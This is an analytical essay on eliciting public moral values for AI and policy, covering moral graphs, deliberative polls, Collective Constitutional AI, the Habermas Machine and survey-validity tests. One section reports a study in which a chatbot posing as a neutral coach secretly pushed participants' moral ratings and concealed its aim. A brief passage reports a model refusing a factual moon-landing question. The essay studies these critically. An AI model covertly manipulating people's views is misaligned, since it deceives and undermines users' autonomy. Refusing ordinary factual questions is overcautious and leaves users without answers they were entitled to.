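Study 5 tested the effect of wording by showing participants the same charts of who would get what, but replacing the description of each principle with a letter. Without the descriptions, the veil no longer had a significant effect on which principle people chose, although those behind it still mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to do the moral reasoning that affects their choice when the principles aren't described. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged"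 in one of the descriptions may have made people more sympathetic to that principle. The study was too small to distinguish between these explanations or to show that the veil's effect had disappeared.

The result also depends on the options people choose between. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that the veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save a larger number. In the harvesting game, it made them give up a larger total to help those with least. Both choices can be reasonable for someone who doesn't know which position they will be in, but a builder can't assume that the veil always leads people to the same principle.

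### Interviews about the values behind a choice

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to find out what people care about when they make a choice. Their method produces a "moral graph", a map with arrows from one value to another that people consider wiser. They tried it with 500 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex and politics:

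1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it asks about a decision in the participant's own life, or about a person they admire.
3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
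4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow.
5. PageRank, a method that Google's founders invented for ranking web pages, finds the wisest values for each kind of situation.

The process took about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt that it represented them well, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair place. These figures measure satisfaction, and a participant can be satisfied with a card that doesn't match their view.

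A transcript the team published shows how this can happen. One woman first said that the girl must not have an abortion because it would be murder. GPT-4 asked about her own life, then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith. GPT-4 told her that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users, but she still said no. It then asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The card doesn't include that limit, and her value went into a graph that the team hopes will guide a chatbot for everyone.

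The interview may have got past a slogan to something the woman cares about, which is why Klingefjord and colleagues present it as a success. But she started with a claim about what is right for anyone, and the card is about following whatever the user already believes. It leaves out her view of abortion, which was the point in dispute.

The stories can influence people too. Before writing one, GPT-4 works out what the first value was about and how the second makes this clearer, so participants read an argument for moving from the first to the second. Their votes were consistent, with only one small loop in the graph, but they would also be consistent if everybody accepted GPT-4's argument. Showing some participants the same story in reverse would be a simple check. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also didn't interview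 anyone twice or vary the interviewer's questions to see whether the same card resulted.

The team tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. When participants chose values for one question, they picked cards from the other two questions 38.3% of the times they saw them, and cards written for that question 38.2% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could equally mean that the cards are vague enough to fit almost anything.

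### Deliberative polls

People can also learn from one another. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how a 20-year public consultation changed the American rules for allocating kidneys. Patients, advocates and experts argued over the trade-offs through many rounds of feedback, and doctors and patient groups praised the result.

Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is much quicker. Organisers survey a representative sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the survey again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll about AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta reported majority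 support for letting chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

Organisers measure success mainly by how opinions change between the two surveys, often comparing participants with people who did not take part. This shows whether the event as a whole changed opinions, but not whether the facts, the other participants or the moderator caused the change. It also doesn't show whether people give stable answers when asked the same question twice, because the event is supposed to change their answers. To test that, researchers would have to survey participants again some time after the event.

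The briefing material also frames the issue, even if every sentence in it is true, because someone has to decide which proposals to include and which arguments to list for each. A briefing about chatbots that remember past conversations could begin with convenience or with surveillance, and give each side equal space either way. To measure the effect of this framing, the organisers would have to give different groups different briefings that both sides accept as fair.

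### Letting the public write a chatbot's principles

Constitutional AI trains a chatbot with a written list of principles, called a constitution. A language model judges which of two responses fits a principle better, and the chatbot learns from these judgements. Companies normally write the principles themselves, but in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the chatbot maker Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 American adults write them.

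Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each participant could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

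Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This scoring method protects a minority better than a simple count of votes, because a statement that one group dislikes can't score well.

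The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many responses could meet the original standard, but the instruction is to choose the one that shows as much respect as possible.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

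None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on Constitutional AI, still described this as an open question. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws principles from people's reasons and values, and has people read two constitutions in random order and compare them. This comparison can show which constitution people prefer, but not how a model trained on it behaves.

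Participants also did not debate each other's statements, although the process was described as "online deliberation". They read the statements and voted on each one once. The researchers didn't test whether people would vote the same way later or on a reworded statement. They think their starting statements made little difference because later participants mostly saw statements from other participants, but they didn't test this with a different starting set.

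Choosing statements that nearly everyone accepts also favours vague ones. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the principle that the model should choose the response with the most good qualities, which people can vote for even if they disagree about abortion. Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, which is the hard part.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is designed to draft a statement that everyone in a small group can accept. A team at Google DeepMind published it in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion.

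Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule uses these predictions to select the drafts that the participants see. The participants rank these drafts and criticise the top one. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the group also ranks. Each person then chooses between the top drafts from the two rounds. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

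*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), an overview, reports that 5,734 people in Britain took part and calls them all a representative sample. Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the machine's inventors, say that only some of the experiments used a representative sample. People slightly preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the figure as just over 56%, where 50% would be a tie. Participants also approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided afterwards.

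The first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to the minority's share of the group, and the revised statements gave them more weight. Whether that is fair is a moral question, as it was for the averaging methods in the previous section.

People's approval doesn't show that a statement is right or well informed. The machine gives its users no facts, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, and never lets them talk to each other. If everyone in a group shares a false belief, a statement that repeats it will win their approval. Tessler and colleagues also warn that seeking approval from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. The findings they summarise compare opinions before and after the discussion, but include no test of whether the new opinions lasted or whether a differently worded question would have led to a different statement. Some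 critics reject the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a 2025 article by Volpe, which argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching it.

Recent work has concentrated on reaching more people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then looking for agreement among the groups' statements. That still takes up participants' time, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves effort but removes the person's own reflection, which was the main reason to trust the result more than a survey.

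*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A developer who used AI-assisted discussions to decide how AI should behave would hear too little from the sceptics.

### When a chatbot leads the conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI interviewer was given an aim beyond collecting answers. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

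After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Forty-seven participants rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later. The table gives average ratings for the 26 of them whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions:

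| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Harmless topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report very large effects, with *d* between 0.74 and 1.58 just after the conversation and between 1.04 and 2.27 two weeks later (the abstract gives 2.07 instead of 2.27). Dividing each change by the ordinary spread of the ratings, as with the framing effects earlier, gives a *d* of about 0.95 at both times for the stricter view, and about 0.45 and then 0.53 for the more lenient view. These are still substantial effects for a five-minute conversation. According to the abstract, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

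The immediate effect is better established than the lasting one. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody talks to them. Since the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, this drift looks like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by comparing acts with similar starting ratings. During the session, ratings changed only after the persuasive conversations. But over the following two weeks, high ratings also fell for acts that participants had never discussed. The researchers don't report how the two conditions compare from the first rating to the last.

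The experiment also can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of reflection, because the comparison conversations were about other topics. Five minutes of honest discussion might also have moved people towards the middle by helping them see the other side. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, since they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is arguing with them without finding that person more convincing.

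This matters for elicitation because a participant would find it hard to tell the persuasive chatbot from an interviewer who only wanted to find out what they think. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It restated the case, asked for the participant's reasons and offered another perspective.

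### Is a changed answer a better one?

Some changes are clearly improvements. If someone opposes giving kidneys to 70-year-olds because they think the operation rarely works at that age, they should reconsider when they learn that it often does. The veil of ignorance can also improve an answer by removing a selfish reason for it.

Most of the changes described above are harder to judge, because people changed how much weight they gave to something and no fact shows which weight is right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that choices deserve more authority when people still endorse them on reflection. But the chatbot in Hong Kong chose which way to argue from the participant's rating alone, without considering which view was better, and the new ratings still seem to have lasted. A view can last because the person has understood something or because someone talked them into it. People can also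 be satisfied with the process, or agree as a group, for either reason.

Simply telling people to think harder isn't enough either, since it did nothing to reduce order effects in the study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman.

A good argument is a legitimate influence on people's answers, though, even if a moderator or a machine supplies it. When interviewers in the kidney study asked people for their reasons, a few changed their minds, perhaps because they had never thought about those reasons before. One-shot surveys also influence answers by how they frame their questions, and nobody is there to point out what the wording leaves out.

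It is hard to tell whether a good argument or skilful persuasion changed someone's mind. One test would be to randomly assign similar people to interviewers with opposing views, and have each interviewer make the best honest case for their side. If both groups ended up with much the same view, the interviewers' leanings probably wouldn't be the cause. If each group moved towards its interviewer's view, the answers would reflect the interviewers' views as well as the public's. None of the studies above included this test.

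## What should an elicitation method have to show before anyone relies on it?

American courts faced a similar question when economists began using surveys to put a price on environmental damage. An oil spill can be a loss even to people who never visit the coast, because they value the existence of the birds and beaches. Their behaviour doesn't reveal how much they value these things, so economists ask them what they would pay to prevent another spill. Critics said the answers were inconsistent and that people didn't take the questions seriously. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, asked a panel of six experts whether the method could be trusted.

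Arrow, Solow and colleagues concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) that contingent valuation surveys can be reliable enough to serve as the starting point for a court's decision about damages. But they put the burden of proof on the designers, who have to show by experiment that their survey doesn't have the known faults. The same burden would suit a moral survey whose answers may be used to decide who gets a kidney. Later guidelines, such as *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies*, cover more kinds of valuation survey and draw on two more decades of research.

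### Why consistency isn't enough

Answers can be stable and predictable yet contain no information about which patient should get a kidney. Suppose someone is asked to choose between pairs of patients and always picks the one on the left. If the survey shows the same pairs in the same layout a week later, their response stability is 100%. Rewording the question doesn't change their answers, because they don't read it. A model trained on their first answers would also predict the later ones perfectly.

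Swapping the patients' positions would expose this shortcut but could miss others. Someone who looks only at the patients' ages will choose the same patient wherever each one appears. They may believe only age matters, or they may have stopped reading after the first line.

Social scientists distinguish the reliability of a measurement from its validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the distinction to computer science, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples of poor reliability is a formula that rated teachers by their students' test scores. It gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

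Their best example of poor validity comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but used models that predicted each patient's future costs. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have solved this. Similarly, a model can predict people's clicks very accurately even if the clicks are a poor guide to their moral views.

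Researchers often check a new measure by comparing it with an older one, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives false confidence if nobody has properly tested the older one. For example, two forced-choice surveys could both show that people want cars to spare women, because neither lets people choose equal treatment. Jacobs and Wallach also treat validity as a matter of degree, so passing a test makes a survey more trustworthy without proving that it is right.

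### Five tests

| Test | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | How often people change their answer to the same question on another day | Answers change almost as often as coin flips would |
| Equivalent questions | How many more answers change when the wording or task changes too | A different option comes out ahead |
| Relevant changes | How far answers move when a fact that should matter changes | Answers stay the same or move the wrong way |
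| Endorsement | How many people accept the rule built from their answers | People reject the rule, or would accept any rule |
| Prediction | How well the answers predict later judgements outside the survey | A simple guess does as well |

Asking the same people a question again shows whether individuals change their answers. Arrow and colleagues also wanted designers to survey fresh samples at different times and average the results. They said a clear trend would cast doubt on the findings. A moral survey about driverless cars could need this too, because a fatal crash in the news might change everyone's answers for a month.

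Testing whether people answer equivalent questions the same way requires someone to decide which questions are equivalent, and people may disagree about that. For lawsuits, the panel advised that both sides approve the important features of a survey before it starts, if possible. Designers of a kidney survey could likewise ask patient groups with opposing views to agree beforehand that two wordings state the same facts. That would prevent a later argument over whether a changed answer was a framing effect or a sensible response to different information.

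Economists learned from a study of birds why it is useful to test whether answers change when a relevant detail changes. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Asking the same people the same question again would not have revealed this problem. Defenders of the method pointed out that the survey had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so the programmes may have seemed much the same. Critics thought people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

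In a survey about allocating kidneys, researchers could tell one group that patient A would gain 5 years of life and another group that A would gain 20, with everything else the same. If support for A is no higher in the second group, people may have ignored the number. Arrow and colleagues advise against showing every amount to every respondent, since people may respond differently when they see the numbers side by side.

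This test requires the researchers to make a moral judgement about which facts ought to matter. Someone who thinks every patient has an equal claim, however long they would live, will fail the test without making any mistake. A safer version would change a fact that almost everyone agrees is relevant, such as whether the transplant is likely to work at all.

To test endorsement, researchers turn a person's answers into a rule, describe it in plain words with a few cases it would decide, and ask whether the person accepts it. The Moral Machine's sliders provided a partial test. The most common setting for social status was equality, and Awad and colleagues concluded from this that people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices. The original answers about social status therefore fail the endorsement test.

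People may also accept a rule built from their own answers out of politeness or because it sounds reasonable. Showing some participants a rule built from a stranger's answers would reveal this. If 85% accept their own rule and 80% accept the stranger's, the 85% is very weak evidence that the method captured each person's own views.

A valid measure should predict something outside the survey as well as answers within it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this predictive validity from the usual check of hiding some survey answers and predicting them from the rest. Economists have tested whether survey answers predict real payments. In a 1991 study, John Duffield and David Patterson asked one group whether they would give to a fund that kept water flowing in two Montana rivers, and another for an actual donation. More people said they would give than gave, although the amounts were similar among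 those who agreed to give something. Arrow and colleagues suggest checking surveys against real referendums as well.

However, a difference between what people say and what they do needs careful interpretation. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, report that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. They treat this as a conflict between words and behaviour, but part of the gap could arise because women who choose to have the test are more likely to act on the result.

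### A study plan

A study of several hundred people could run the first two tests together. One version would work like this:

1. Researchers recruit 600 people, expecting about 400 to finish.
2. In the first session, everyone judges 24 pairs of kidney patients. Half the participants read how much longer each patient would live with a transplant. The other half read how much sooner each would die without one. People can choose a patient, say that both have an equal claim, or say "I can't decide".
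3. Two weeks later, everyone judges the same 24 pairs again. For each person, the software randomly picks eight pairs to repeat unchanged and eight to show in the other wording. It turns the remaining eight into a rating task, in which people score the strength of each patient's claim.
4. In both sessions, the software decides at random which patient appears on the left.

The random choice of pairs matters because some pairs are harder than others. If the researchers reworded all the hard pairs and repeated the easy ones unchanged, they would mistake difficulty for an effect of wording.

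Suppose people change 15% of their answers to the unchanged pairs and 25% of their answers to the reworded ones. Only the extra 10 percentage points can be attributed to wording. Without the unchanged pairs, the researchers would have attributed all 25 to it. With 400 people and eight pairs of each kind, the margin of error on the 10 points is about two points either way. The researchers would use the same 15% as the baseline for the rating task.

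The 10 points don't mean that wording affected one person in ten. Leave aside the people who choose neither patient, and suppose that someone picks patient A with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. Across both wordings, the extra chance that their answer changes is

extra changes = (*p* − *q*)²

Two different groups of people could therefore produce the same result. In the first, 10% of people always choose A under one wording and always choose B under the other. The other 90% change about one answer in six, whether or not the wording changes. In the second, 60% of people never change an answer, while 40% choose A three times out of four under one wording and once in four under the other. Both groups change 15% of their answers when the same question is repeated and 25% when the wording changes. The researchers would have to ask the same people more than twice to find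 out which group they had.

The planned sample is also too small to judge each pair of patients separately. About 133 people would see any given pair unchanged and another 133 would see it reworded, so the margin of error on the extra changes would be nearly 10 percentage points. Cutting that margin to five points would take about 1,450 people who finish the study.

The other three tests need only a few additions. In the first session, the researchers could add four pairs, telling half the participants that patient A would gain 5 years and the rest that patient A would gain 20. At the end of the second session, they could ask participants to judge a rule built from either their own answers or a stranger's. Some months later, they could send participants a short news report about a hospital's decision and ask whether the hospital was right.

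If people change 15% of their answers when the same questions are simply repeated, even a perfect model will fail to predict some of the answers in the second session. If every answer is equally likely to change, people give their usual answer about 92% of the time, and no model can do better than that. If all the changes come from 30% of the questions, which people answer at random, the limit is 85%. A model that predicts 80% of answers correctly is therefore only 5 to 12 percentage points below the limit.

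### Reporting the results

A single percentage for each question would hide most of what such a study finds. The researchers could instead label each result as settled, dependent on the question, or undecided. In this invented example, the middle columns show patient A's share among people who chose a patient:

| Pair | Longer life | Earlier death | Rating | Same answer when repeated | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
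| 1 | 91% | 89% | 90% | 97% | Settled |
| 2 | 52% | 50% | 51% | 96% | Settled, but people disagree |
| 3 | 62% | 44% | 57% | 85% | Dependent on the question |
| 4 | 51% | 49% | 52% | 66% | Undecided |

A survey that asks each question once would show the same near-even split on pairs 2 and 4. But on pair 2 people hold firm and opposing views, so a builder has to find a fair way to handle the disagreement. On pair 4 most people have no firm view, and a rule that followed the 51% would give patient A every kidney based on answers that many people would change if asked again two weeks later.

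Researchers should set the limits for each label before they see the answers, because otherwise they may choose the limits that make the results look best. They should also publish the exact wording and order of the questions and make the data available, as Arrow and colleagues require of surveys on environmental damage.

An "undecided" label is more useful if people can explain it. The NOAA panel wanted every survey to include a "no-answer" option and to ask those who chose it why, without suggesting a reason. It gave four examples of reasons: the person finds the options about equal, needs more time or information, wants the decision made by someone else or in some other way, or is bored and wants to finish. In kidney allocation, the first might support a lottery and the second a longer interview. The third raises doubts about using a survey at all, and the fourth should count as missing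 data.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that even if respondents find two patients equal, the patients themselves care which of them is chosen. A hospital that uses the survey still needs a defensible way to choose between them.

### Cost and dropout

The second session would roughly double the cost of collecting answers. At the pace of the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 28 pairs take about 10 minutes, so the first session would take 600 people a total of 100 hours. If 400 of them return for 15 minutes, that adds 100 hours. At an assumed $12 an hour, participants' pay would rise from $1,200 to $2,400, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. That is a small expense for a rule that a hospital might follow for years, although following people up for months or recruiting enough people for 1,450 to finish would cost much more.

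Interviews cost even more. Arrow and colleagues preferred to question people face to face, partly to keep them motivated, and estimated that telephone calls would cut interviewing costs by a third to a half. They expected the expense to limit the method to fairly large oil spills. A moral survey could limit the expense by asking most people online and interviewing a smaller number about the questions that turn out to be undecided.

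Dropout is harder to fix with money. In Boerstler and colleagues' first study, only 17 of the 30 people recruited answered all 600 questions, and in their second, only 29 of 82 did. Two short sessions are much less demanding than ten, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong lost almost half their participants over three sessions.

Dropout alone can't explain a gap between 15% and 25% in the plan above, because the same people supply both figures, but it could make both unrepresentative. If the 200 people who left would have changed 30% of their answers on repetition, the true figure for all 600 would be 20%, not 15%. The researchers can't observe how those 200 would have answered, but they can compare the first-session answers and response times of those who left and those who stayed, and report how much the result would change under different assumptions.

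Excluding careless answers creates a similar problem. Arrow and colleagues note that even very good surveys miss at least 20% of the people they are meant to reach. If researchers then remove every odd-looking answer, the remaining answers may come from what Arrow and colleagues call "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts". A builder who wants to know what the public thinks should see the results with and without the exclusions.

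### What would stable answers justify?

Even if a survey about driverless cars passed all five tests, the philosopher John Harris would object to letting it decide who dies. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he attacked the Moral Machine for reasons unrelated to whether people's answers are stable or depend on the wording. Savulescu and colleagues quote him as calling its work "useless" and saying it would be "outrageous in the extreme" to let citizens or companies settle such matters by preference. If he is right, better surveys don't help, because a majority with firm, well-informed views has no more right to choose the victims than a careless one.

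Awad and colleagues had made a weaker claim than the one Harris attacks. They argued that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer, which doesn't commit anyone to following those preferences. Awad told Knight Science Journalism, "We don't believe [the users' decisions] should be implemented". The team repeats this in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, and adds that officials who overrule the public need to know what reaction to expect and how to explain themselves. Harris could accept this and still think the public is wrong.

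But the team also suggests that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. Their example is the German ethics commission, which recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting victims against one another. A car probably couldn't always do both. If public opinion settles such cases, preference decides who is spared in them, and Harris's objection applies. It applies even more to the program by Noothigattu and colleagues, which was designed to choose an outcome by predicting visitors' votes.

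Savulescu and colleagues reject both extremes. They doubt that Harris can rely on moral theory alone, because the theories disagree. In the switch version of the trolley problem, a utilitarian must divert the trolley, some philosophers who believe in strict duties say diverting it is wrong, and a strict egalitarian should presumably flip a coin. Moral theories also depend on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, who are susceptible to framing too. Leaving out the public would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that in a democracy, public support is some reason for a policy, though not a decisive one.

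They are equally firm that some preferences should count for nothing, however strong. If people wanted cars to spare members of their own ethnic group, policymakers should ignore that preference. The belief that women are inferior was once almost universal, and people who held it would probably have given the same answer every week, however the question was worded, so a survey from that time could have passed most of the tests above.

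Savulescu and colleagues propose a solution with two stages. Researchers first screen the answers for framing effects, order effects and passing moods, and make sure people had time to think. Policymakers and others then check the remaining answers against the main ethical theories. The Moral Machine's preference for sparing women fails at the second stage, since none of the three theories they consider supports it. The preference for sparing the young is harder to assess. Utilitarians would generally support it because the young have more life ahead of them, but the German commission prohibits any distinction by age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for resolving conflicts between the theories.

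They are too generous to the Moral Machine at the first stage. They conclude that its answers probably reflect robust views, partly because written and pictorial versions of the accidents gave the same results. That rules out one effect of presentation but doesn't show whether individuals would repeat their answers. Bigman and Gray had also already found that most people chose to treat young and old equally when given that option. By the NOAA panel's standard, the survey's designers still bear the burden of proof for its findings on age.

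*Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* criticises the experiment's design and the use of lay opinion to set rules, but concludes that research on what people think has an important role in discussions of regulation.

### Matching the tests to the use

A carmaker or government that wants to know what the public will accept needs, above all, a method that predicts public reaction. The answers don't always have to stay the same across wordings. If newspapers will describe every crash in terms of who died, a survey in those words may predict the reaction better than a neutral one. Harris's objection is weakest here, because policymakers can use such a forecast without giving the public's view any moral authority.

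Answers that are meant as evidence of what is right have to meet a stricter standard. They should stay the same when the question is repeated or replaced with an equivalent one. They should also respond to changes in the relevant facts, since a person who would give the same answer whatever the facts were is not judging the case. If the answers also predict how people will vote or what they will buy, that adds little evidence, because people can act against their own moral views. Even answers that meet this standard would need support from arguments, because everyone might share the same prejudice.

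If the aim is to give people a say, endorsement is the most important test. People should see what rule their answers would produce, including its least attractive results, and be able to reject it. Repetition also matters, but people with settled views don't have to convince the researchers that they are right, any more than voters do. Patients' rights still limit what a majority can impose on them. None of the five tests checks who answers, so a survey of four hundred people from an online panel could pass them all while the patients on the waiting list had no say.
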